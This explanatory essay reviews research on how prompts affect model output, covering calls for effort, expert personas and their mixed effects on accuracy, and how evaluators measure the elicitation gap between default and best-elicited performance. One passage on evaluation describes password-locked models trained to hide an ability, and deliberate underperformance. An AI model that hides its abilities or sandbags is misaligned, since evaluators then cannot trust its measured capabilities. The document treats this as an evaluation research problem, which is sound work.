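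Length tracked the requested level of complexity much more closely than jargon or the number of facts did. Panigrahi and August found that the extra text sometimes explained a point in simpler words, the opposite of what a more expert reader would need. Complexity isn't the same as quality, but a request for slightly better work could go wrong in the same way, because the model might write more simply because length is the easiest thing to change.

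### What else could explain the gains?

Text length is also an obvious possible explanation for the results of Zhou and Ackerman's contest. Calls for effort added an average of 17 words to essays, 14 to grant abstracts and 66 to failure reports. The judges tended to prefer the longer text of a pair, about as strongly in the comparison of incentives, where the prompts hardly affected length. Harmful causes shortened essays by 15 words, abstracts by 20 and failure reports by 25.

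But these differences in length are modest. The 17 extra words in an essay are less than half the standard deviation of the length difference within a pair of essays. The call for effort improved translations without notably changing their length, and "world-class" did the same for essays. Zhou and Ackerman also had a separate model rate specific qualities of a sample of the texts. After they adjusted for length, the call for effort still raised the ratings for depth of argument in essays, concreteness of the proposed fixes in failure reports, and overall quality of grant abstracts.

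It is harder to rule out that the judges simply preferred polished writing, because the separate rater was also a language model. The call for effort added about 10 rare words per 1,000 to both essays and grant abstracts, and the judges tended to favor texts with more rare words. In translations, the rater found clear gains in fluency and structure, but none of its four measures of accuracy, such as whether names and numbers matched the Chinese text, showed a clear gain that the judges also favored. The translations may already have been accurate, or the call for effort may have made them read better without making them more faithful. The failure reports also described the damage more specifically, which is an improvement only if the details are true.

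The call for effort might also have made the task clearer. Zhou and Ackerman told the model in both versions of the prompt that judges would pick the best text, so the call can't have helped simply by revealing that quality mattered. But they wrote a different exhortation for each task and don't print the wording. If the one for essays mentioned depth or style, it gave the model something specific to work on. The COMPASS results make this explanation plausible, since the only request that clearly helped there was for a property the neutral prompt didn't mention.

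Phrases such as "world-class" may help because they tend to appear near good essays in the training text, which is the explanation closest to Karpathy's original argument. If so, familiar wording should work better than unusual wording with the same meaning. If the assistant is instead carrying out a request, both should work about equally well. Zhou and Ackerman compared only one exhortation per task with none, so their results can't show whether the exact words matter.

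One experiment could separate these explanations. It would give the same models the same tasks with several endings to the prompt:

- no addition
- a neutral sentence as long as the exhortation
- a list of what the judges look for
- a call for effort in common words
- a call for effort in words that people rarely use
- the list together with the common call for effort

Half the runs would use a fixed word count. The tasks would include details that a program or an expert could check, such as figures in a passage for translation or a contradiction in the timeline of a technical failure. Human experts would judge a sample of the texts without knowing which prompts produced them.

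If the request for effort works by making the task clearer, it should add little once the prompt lists the judges' criteria. If it works by making answers longer, its advantage should disappear when the word count is fixed. If familiar phrases are responsible, the rarely used wording should not help. If the judges merely like polish, the model judges should report an improvement that the experts and the factual checks do not confirm. An advantage that held up in all of these tests would be good evidence that the assistant does less than it can unless it is asked for more.

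## Does telling a model that it is an expert make it more accurate?

Prompting guides have long recommended expert personas. In June 2023, a popular guide on Reddit suggested "Act as a" followed by a role. Research on the idea grew quickly, but much of it was weak. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve a model's work. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, and several had no comparison without a persona, so they couldn't show that the persona caused any improvement.

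There is some evidence that such prompts improve writing, since Zhou and Ackerman's judges preferred texts whose prompts described the writer as "world-class" to those whose prompts said "skilled". But judges reward how an essay is written as well as what it says. Experts give right answers more often than novices, and they also differ in vocabulary, structure, caution and what they choose to mention.

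### Tests on factual questions

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 162 roles, from lawyer and software engineer to mother and stranger, and tested them on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. No role reliably improved accuracy over giving no role, and some lowered it. The paper first appeared in 2023, and its newest models date from 2024.

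If a persona brings out expert knowledge, a model told it is a lawyer should answer legal questions better than one told it is a doctor. Roles that matched the subject did better than roles that didn't, but only by 0.4 percentage points, or one question in 250. Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose considerably if they picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. Some of that gain must be luck, because a model whose answer varies among four options will probably give the right one at least once across 162 roles. None of their methods for picking the role in advance did much better than choosing at random.

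In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) found that personas had a larger effect on the behavior of seven models than 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" did, so personas do more than add random variation in wording. But these changes aren't necessarily improvements. The title of a Wharton School report by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) states its conclusion: *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy*.

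Luz de Araujo and colleagues found slightly better results across nine models and 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the type of persona, expert personas improved accuracy or made no clear difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. Averaged over all models, a fixed label such as "expert in math" brought no clear gain. The personas that did help were ones another language model wrote for each question, such as "expert in ancient history". These personas also contain information about the question's topic. For example, "expert in properties of the ceiling function" identifies which piece of mathematics to use, so the gain may come from that hint instead of the claim of expertise.

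*Cognitive Enhancement* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result. An expert persona raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 84.1% to 85.6% on MMLU and from 83.4% to 85.2% on a corrected version of the test. Smaller models gained less, and a version with 4 billion parameters did slightly worse with the persona on both tests. Zhuang and colleagues therefore suggest that stronger models benefit more. But they tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and Zheng and colleagues found that none of their 162 roles made a clear difference to the larger but earlier Qwen2.5-72B.

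### Lower accuracy and better marks

Other experiments have found that expert personas reduce accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six models with 12 personas, each in three lengths. The shortest versions had about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and the longest had about 150. In their main comparison, accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. They measured the probability the model gave each answer letter, so badly formatted answers can't explain the drop.

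Those figures closely match those of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The next table gives MMLU accuracy for all five models with full results, which have only 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The personas went into the system message, the instructions that come before the user's text, and replaced any default one. The two R1 models are reasoning-distilled, meaning they were trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

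| Model | Default settings | Empty system message | Average of 12 personas | Persona matched to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | not tested | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

Every model did worse with a persona, but I doubt that the expertise was the cause. Removing the default message alone lowered Llama's score by more than 4 points. The matched persona then cut its score on social science questions from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had only lost access to its knowledge would guess, so something else must have gone wrong, perhaps a bias towards one answer letter.

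The persona for social science wasn't even an expert in the subject. For that group of subjects and a miscellaneous one, Hu and colleagues used a description of a helpful assistant. Qwen's whole loss with matched personas came from these two groups, while its scores in science and the humanities stayed exactly the same. (Their separate comparison of persona lengths does report losses in all four groups.)

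Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, and had another language model mark the answers from 1 to 10. The longest personas raised the marks in writing, role-play, reasoning, science and extracting information from text, but lowered them in coding, maths and the humanities. Each category has only ten questions, so the smaller changes could easily be chance. The pattern also varied by model, and Mistral's marks fell in all eight categories.

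Mistral's average mark for maths fell from 9.05 to 6.10 when it was given the persona of a mathematician. Asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, it correctly answered 35/36 without the persona, since only a double one gives less. With the persona, it wrongly counted nine ways of rolling less than 3. Yet when Mistral compared its own answers, it chose the mathematician's in 68 of 100 cases, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a preference for longer, more elaborate answers. A user who couldn't do the sum might also choose the worse answer.

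In the reasoning-distilled models, every persona raised scores in reasoning, coding and science, whatever its supposed field. An expert persona matched to the subject was little better than a random one. Hu and colleagues suggest that any long, structured prompt triggers the reasoning these models learned from DeepSeek-R1, which would mean that the gain has nothing to do with expertise.

### Personas in real requests

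Exam questions leave little room for differences in style, but people mostly use personas for open-ended work. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took about 1,340 tasks from real conversations in which a user had given a chatbot a role. They made two versions of each prompt, one with the role and one without. Both versions included one to three requirements that a program could check, such as a ban on commas or an exact number of sentences. A simulated user continued each conversation for up to five turns, and a language model marked the answers against a checklist for the task.

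The table shows how the scores changed when the prompt included the role, in points out of 100. Expert depth covers things such as sensible priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases. In the last column, a negative number means more unsupported detail, such as invented statistics or citations:

| Model | Expert depth | Correctness | Explicit requirements | Avoiding unsupported detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
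| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +6.1 | −24.5 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +6.6 | −27.0 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +8.0 | −27.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 | −0.8 |

Expert depth rose clearly in six of the eight models, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama-3.3-70B. Three human annotators who didn't know which answers came from a persona largely agreed with the judge on this measure. Longer answers account for part of the gain, since the improvement in the Qwen models was about half as large among pairs of similar length.

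The extra depth can change an answer's content as well as its tone. One task asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. The model described a generic prediction program when it was given no role. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", it warned that the large amounts of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury because the brain may swell. The model must already have known this, and the role led it to include it.

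The correctness column appears to favor expert personas, but the result depends on the judge. The main judge was the largest Qwen model. When Ji and colleagues had four models from different developers re-mark 200 pairs, Qwen and Gemini rated correctness slightly higher with the persona, while GPT-5.4 and Claude rated it slightly lower. All four found more expert depth with the persona, although Claude found only a very small increase. Judges can therefore recognize an expert's manner more consistently than they can assess correctness.

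The evidence that a role makes models worse at following explicit requirements is much stronger, because a program checked the responses and every model got worse. GPT-5.4 met all the requirements in 78.4% of cases without a role and 58.3% with one. In one example, a user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a type of salary in German text, and banned commas from the response. The response without a role contained only the pattern. The response with an "analyst" role also introduced the pattern, explained it and noted that it contained no commas "as per your instruction", but the response itself contained four.

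Ji and colleagues explain this as a conflict between the requirements and the way such a professional would normally answer. The example fits that explanation, and so does the fact that compliance fell more for requirements about the body of the text than for those about titles or section labels. Llama's results fit it less well, because its answers gained almost no expert depth, yet its compliance fell the most.

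Ji and colleagues also write in their abstract that personas increase unsupported detail, but their table supports only a weak version of this claim. The changes run from −2.5 to +0.9, and GPT-5.4 improved. In the Qwen models, the effect disappeared after an adjustment for answer length. Direct comparisons favored the plain answer on this measure in all six models that had them, so there may be a small real effect. The reason is probably that longer and more specific answers give a model more chances to invent something. Ji and colleagues didn't check the details against outside sources, so some unsupported details may be true.

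### What does a persona select?

On the imitation account, an expert persona can shift the model towards higher-quality text, as the claim of full marks did in the physics example, or it can make the model copy the habits of people who use that title. Only the first effect would make the model more accurate in general.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues varied the persona's stated education from "uneducated" to graduate level, and each step up added an average of 0.7 percentage points to accuracy. Each step towards a narrower specialism added 0.8 points, and each step towards the right field added 0.2. These effects are in the direction the imitation account predicts, but they are tiny. A persona can improve accuracy only a little if the assistant already aims for the right answer, even when told to play a schoolchild.

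The second effect can be large. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well medical language models decide whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Telling the models that they were emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on 1,466 cases of suspected stroke from an emergency department. The same personas often lowered accuracy by about 10 points on 201 routine cases.

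Better medical knowledge should have helped with both groups. The personas also made the models more likely to classify a case as an emergency, in one model by up to 21 percentage points. This tendency alone could produce both results, because a model that sends everyone to the emergency department will be right about every real emergency and wrong about every minor complaint. Emergency staff mostly see patients who might be seriously ill, so a model imitating them would also treat serious illness as likely.

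Hu and colleagues propose a different explanation for their results, that a persona puts a model into an instruction-following mode, which improves style and format but interferes with the recall of facts from pretraining. This would explain why longer personas lowered MMLU scores more, and why Llama, which they consider the model most thoroughly trained to follow system messages, lost so much. But it doesn't fit the science category, where answers depend heavily on recall and marks went up. Ji and colleagues' results are a bigger problem, because a model in an instruction-following mode should follow explicit requirements better, and all eight models followed them less.

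A simpler possibility is that the extra text distracts the model. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested this with irrelevant personas, such as "Your name is Kai" or "Your favorite color is green". In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points, counting only the worst of 12 names or six colors for each task. The average effect was smaller but also negative. The imitation account doesn't predict this, since people who like green are presumably no worse at maths. Distraction would also explain why Llama-3.3-70B lost track of explicit requirements without gaining any depth.

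The amount of text can't be the whole problem, though. Zhuang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same role prompt in eight languages at once, and its accuracy on MMLU rose from 78.2% to 84.7%. Repeating the prompt in a single language also helped. They never repeated the plain question without a persona, so the repetition may explain the gain, but if extra text easily distracted the model, its accuracy should have fallen. Irrelevant or unfamiliar text may do more harm than long text.

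Zhuang and colleagues argue that a persona works only if the model understands the role and its field. To test this, they took seven subjects in which a simple persona had hurt Qwen3-4B's performance and gave the model fuller descriptions of the expert. The loss fell from 7% to zero in college physics and from 9% to 4% in anatomy. This is weak support because they chose subjects where the first wording had done badly, and almost any new wording would probably have looked better there.

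I think the imitation account explains the gains better than the losses. A persona selects the approach an expert in that role would take to the task, including what to mention and what to worry about. The losses on factual questions seem to depend more on how a model handles additional text. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that model size made no clear difference to the harm done by irrelevant details. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026.

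### When is a persona worth using?

A persona is most useful when the expert's manner is part of what the user wants. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model, answer 1,140 open-ended questions. Some asked for advice, for example about chest pain on climbing stairs. Others asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. Another language model marked the answers from 1 to 5:

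| Average mark | No persona | General expert | Specific role chosen for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Expert depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| All criteria, questions asking for advice | 4.38 | 4.39 | 4.40 |
| All criteria, questions asking for an explanation | 4.44 | 4.33 | 4.32 |

With the expert prompt, accuracy hardly changed, but answers became deeper and less clear. For advice, the gain in depth and the loss of clarity roughly cancelled out, with a slight overall gain in medicine and psychology, where caution and a structured answer are valuable. For explanations, the plain prompt was better. The differences are small, and the result for advice could easily reverse depending on how much a user values clarity.

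It therefore makes sense to leave the persona out when asking for facts, calculations or plain explanations. A persona is also risky when the answer has to meet strict requirements, unless a program or a person checks the answer afterwards. A user who knows what an expert would add can ask for it directly, such as the main risks of a treatment and the cases in which it would be dangerous. A persona is more useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask for, but it has to fit the situation as well as the subject, since an emergency physician may be the wrong person to ask about a mild headache.

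Luz de Araujo and colleagues had models first answer without a persona, then revise the answer as an expert. In models with at least 70 billion parameters, this kept the benefits of expert personas and reduced the harm from irrelevant details, but smaller models did worse with it.

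## What does this imply for measuring what a model can do?

Changing the label in a prompt from "high" to "low" halved one model's score on school maths problems, and telling another model that it was a mathematician cut its average mark for maths by a third. Neither change altered the model's parameters. A test score therefore measures how a model performs with a particular prompt, and anyone who wants to know what the model can do has to test it with more than one prompt.

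### Capability and the elicitation gap

The OpenAI team that tested Codex in 2021 wanted to say that it wrote worse code after buggy examples than it was able to write, so they needed a definition of ability that didn't depend on the prompt. Under their definition, a model can be capable of a task even if it doesn't show this in ordinary use. It counts as capable if someone can get it to perform the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, by altering the network's internals, or by any other technique that draws on existing abilities without adding new ones. It also counts as capable if it can do something else that requires the ability. For example, a model that correctly answers English questions about a French document must be able to read French, even if it refuses to translate.

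The hard part of this definition is "without adding new ones", because a dataset far smaller than the pretraining data could still teach a model a great deal. A thousandth of a 12-trillion-token training run is 12 billion tokens, or about 90,000 books of 100,000 words each. Fine-tuning is better evidence of an existing ability when the dataset is small and contains little that would help with the test questions.

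Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Write S(m) for the model's true success rate on a set of tasks under method m. The elicitation gap is

(the highest S(m) among the methods tried) − S(default prompt).

The measured gap depends on which methods the tester tries. In the earlier physics example, where the bare prompt scored 46%, a tester who tried only the claim of full marks would find a gap of 18 points. A tester who could always select the imitator's best work, which was right 90% of the time, would find a gap of 44 points. Nobody can try every method, so apart from sampling error, a measured gap is a lower limit on the true gap.

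### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

A model that proves a theorem under some prompt can prove that theorem, but a model that fails may have failed because of the prompt. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that a sensible prompt would bring out the ability 70% of the time if the model had it. One success shows that the model has the ability, as long as it couldn't have succeeded by luck, while one failure only lowers the probability from 50% to 23%.

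Failures under three unrelated prompts would lower the probability that the model can do the task to less than 3%. But if all three prompts share a flaw, such as leaving out a tool that the task requires, the second and third failures add almost no evidence and the probability stays near 23%. Failures across many phrasings of the same request are therefore weaker evidence than failures across a few very different methods.

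Successes can also mislead, because the model may have memorized the solution, guessed it or found it in the prompt. In its guidelines, METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, treats long word-for-word quotations from existing solutions as a sign of memorization. It also warns that occasional success on very hard tasks may mean that a lucky guess can earn a high score.

### Stronger and weaker methods

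Testers can arrange the methods by how deeply they change the system. The last column shows how each could supply the ability it is supposed to reveal:

| Method | What the tester changes | How it could add ability |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The request, including any quality statement | The request contains a hint |
| Examples | Solved tasks in the prompt | The examples demonstrate the solution method |
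| Tools and setup | Software, memory and number of attempts | A tool does the difficult part |
| Fine-tuning | The parameters | The training data teaches a new skill |
| Changing internal states | The network's activity while it works | The change points to the answer |

Methods further down the table can bring out abilities that better wording doesn't, but they don't always work better than the ones above them. In Maia-2, for example, retraining the output layer recovered far more good moves than amplifying internal features did.

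Researchers can't easily check how well these methods work on an ordinary model, because they don't know what it could do at its best. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained language models to reveal an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Performance with the password showed what the models could do, so the researchers could measure how well each method brought out the ability without it. Fine-tuning worked best. These models are an unusually hard case because they were trained to hide the ability, whereas a model that imitates poor work may only need a better prompt. A model may also underperform deliberately, and better wording may not reveal this.

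*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the techniques that the institute's researchers use. Some are prompts that encourage a model to think strategically or break a task into parts. Others give the model a command line or internet access, generate several answers and choose the best, or have several copies of the model criticize each other's work. The list includes no prompts that claim expertise or plead for effort.

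AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. That range covers elicitation techniques in general, so it doesn't show how much wording alone can improve performance.

The list also includes scaffolds, programs that guide a model through a task step by step. They vary considerably. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a scaffold that carries out only the highest-rated of the possible actions. Claude Code can start additional agents to search through code or plan the next steps. Anthropic has optimized Claude Code for its own models, and OpenAI has done the same with Codex, its recent coding agent (not the 2021 model of that name), so a test that puts every model in the same general scaffold may not show each model's best performance.

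### Which failures should count?

METR's 2024 guidelines aim to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement. One reason is that someone might steal a model and fine-tune it. Another is that a widely available model will have many users, who will try many approaches. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail certain tests.

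Under the guidelines, evaluators first use a development set of tasks to study why the model fails. They call a failure *spurious* if an easy fix would work on almost any task, as when faulty software cuts off the instructions. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A *tradeoff* is a failure whose fix would cause trouble elsewhere. For example, an agent might run out of time because it checks every step, but checking less would cause more mistakes on other tasks.

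The evaluators then run the model on a separate test set, where they may correct spurious failures but must leave the real ones. One of METR's examples of a spurious failure is an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of its token budget left. METR suggests telling the agent how much budget remains and reminding it to check carefully. This combines a call for effort with useful information, and it suits tasks like the block towers, where extra checking improves the result.

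METR also allows evaluators to count a spurious failure as a success, which can overstate ability. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, genuinely fails in 30, and fails in the other 20 because the software crashed. Counting the crashes as successes gives a score of 70%. But the model succeeded in only 62.5% of the 80 runs that didn't crash, and it would probably do about as well if the evaluators repeated the other 20. The higher figure makes sense only if underestimating the model would be a worse mistake than overestimating it.

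METR calls its recommendations reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Its most useful proposed check is to have a second team try to improve the first team's result substantially. If the second team succeeds without giving the model new abilities, the first team's score was too low.

### The best of twenty prompts

Trying many prompts creates a statistical problem. Suppose that a tester tries twenty prompts on the same number of questions, 100 each, and that the model's true success rate is 60% with every one of them. Chance will still make the observed scores differ. The standard deviation of each score is

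√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent values from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt will therefore appear to score

60% + 1.87 × 4.9% ≈ 69%.

A tester who reported this as an elicitation gap of 9 points would be wrong, because the true gap is zero. The table shows the average best score for other numbers of prompts and questions, with a true success rate of 60% throughout:

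| Prompts tried | 100 questions | 400 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| 20 | 69% | 65% | 63% |
| 100 | 72% | 66% | 64% |

These figures treat the prompts' scores as independent. In practice, testers usually give every prompt the same questions, and an unusually easy set raises all the scores together. This shared luck doesn't help one prompt beat another. If it accounts for half the variance, the best of twenty scores on 100 questions will average about 66.5% instead of 69%, which would still look like a worthwhile gain.

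The solution is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. In the example, the winning prompt would average 60% on the new questions. METR uses separate development and test sets for this purpose, and treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a possible sign of overfitting. AISI tells its researchers to avoid data leakage, where information about the test questions influences the choice of method. It also has them report failed attempts, so that readers can see how many methods did worse than the best one.

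A separate test set gives a fair estimate of the chosen prompt's performance, but it doesn't ensure that the tester has chosen the best prompt. Suppose one of the twenty prompts truly scores 65% and the rest 60%. If the scores are independent, the better prompt comes first only about 23% of the time with 100 questions and about 89% of the time with 1,000. The set used to choose the prompt therefore has to be large as well.

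Picking the best prompt separately for each question is far worse, as the test of 162 roles suggested. On a question with four options, even twenty random guesses include the right answer 99.7% of the time. Choosing among many answers is reasonable only if the user could make the same choice without knowing the right answer. A programmer can do this by running tests on twenty programs and keeping one that passes.

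### One model, two scores

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much the setup can matter for current models. It consists of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to discover both by acting. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. If the standard setup is the default, the elicitation gap is about 30 points. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had a larger gap, scoring 49.8% in the standard setup and 97.5% in an adapted one. Astra led Gemini by 20.5 points in the standard setup but by only 2.5 points when each model had its own adapter.

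The setups differ in what a model can keep between moves. In the standard one, a model carries forward notes that it chooses to write down. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses earlier parts of a long conversation. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published a fuller comparison for the previous version of the model. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

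| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, the score rose steeply from low effort to maximum effort, while in the adapted setup effort made almost no difference. A tester who had tried only one setup would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The 99.9% is the best of six scores, and its small lead over the other adapted scores may be luck. But luck can't explain the gap between the setups, because even the lowest adapted score is 34 points above the highest standard one.

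A tester could easily mistake a problem with the setup for a lack of ability. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI then tripled the model's scores by retaining its reasoning and condensing old context, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now reports results with those settings separately.

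That separation also matters when measuring progress. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% would mix an improvement in the model with a change of setup. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Under the Codex team's definition, the higher of the two Astra scores would count as the model's own ability, because the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, only keeps and condenses what the model itself has produced. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in its headline, which it bases on the difference between the two scores. ("Harness" is another word for the software around a model.)

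This is less clear when the setup supplies a strategy. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% on the public games and reached 95.35% with this method. They reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. But taking the better of two runs can at most double an average score, so selection alone could not have raised 13.33% above 26.7%.

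Most of the gain must therefore have come from the new method or the model's use of it. The model wrote the programs, but people told it to work this way, so the result doesn't show that it would have thought of the approach itself. The 99% in the title is even harder to attribute to one model, because Claude Fable 5 replayed the games that Claude Opus 4.8 had done badly on.

### Which score answers which question?

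METR gives an example of an agent that makes six attempts at a 10-point task and scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8. METR would first check whether the task was faulty. If it wasn't, the right figure to report could be the best score (9), the average (3.3) or the worst (0).

The best score matters most for judging danger. If the task were a step in a cyberattack, an attacker could try repeatedly and might need to succeed only once. Some attackers would get closer to the model's best performance than others, since malicious users differ, as AISI points out, in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. An estimate of what an amateur could do with the model should therefore include only methods an amateur could use. An estimate for a well-funded group should also include fine-tuning if the group could obtain the model's parameters.

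For ordinary users, a model's average performance on the prompts they actually write, with the software they have, matters more than its best performance. A tester who optimizes the prompt will overestimate how well the model works for someone who types a short question. A tester who adds an expert persona could underestimate it, since personas sometimes lower accuracy.

Reliability depends on the worst results, and an average can hide them. Suppose that one model always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always fails on the rest. Another has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, independently on each attempt. After ten attempts per question, their results would be:

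| Measure | Always right on 90% of questions | 90% chance on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Right at least once in ten attempts | 90% | almost 100% |
| Right in all ten attempts | 90% | 35% |

The second model is more capable by the Codex team's definition because it can answer every question, but it is less suitable for a job that repeats the same task many times without anyone checking the results. Users also phrase the same request in different ways, so repeating identical prompts measures only part of this problem. A reliability test should also vary the wording and count a question as passed only if the model gets every version right.

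The standard ARC-AGI-3 setup suits a separate purpose, comparing developers' models, because it tests every model under the same conditions. Those conditions can still favor one model over another, for example if one writes better notes and another depends more on its hidden reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% is therefore a fair measure of how it plays with only its own notes, and its 100% is better evidence of what it can do. Neither score shows how consistently it would play over many runs of the same games.
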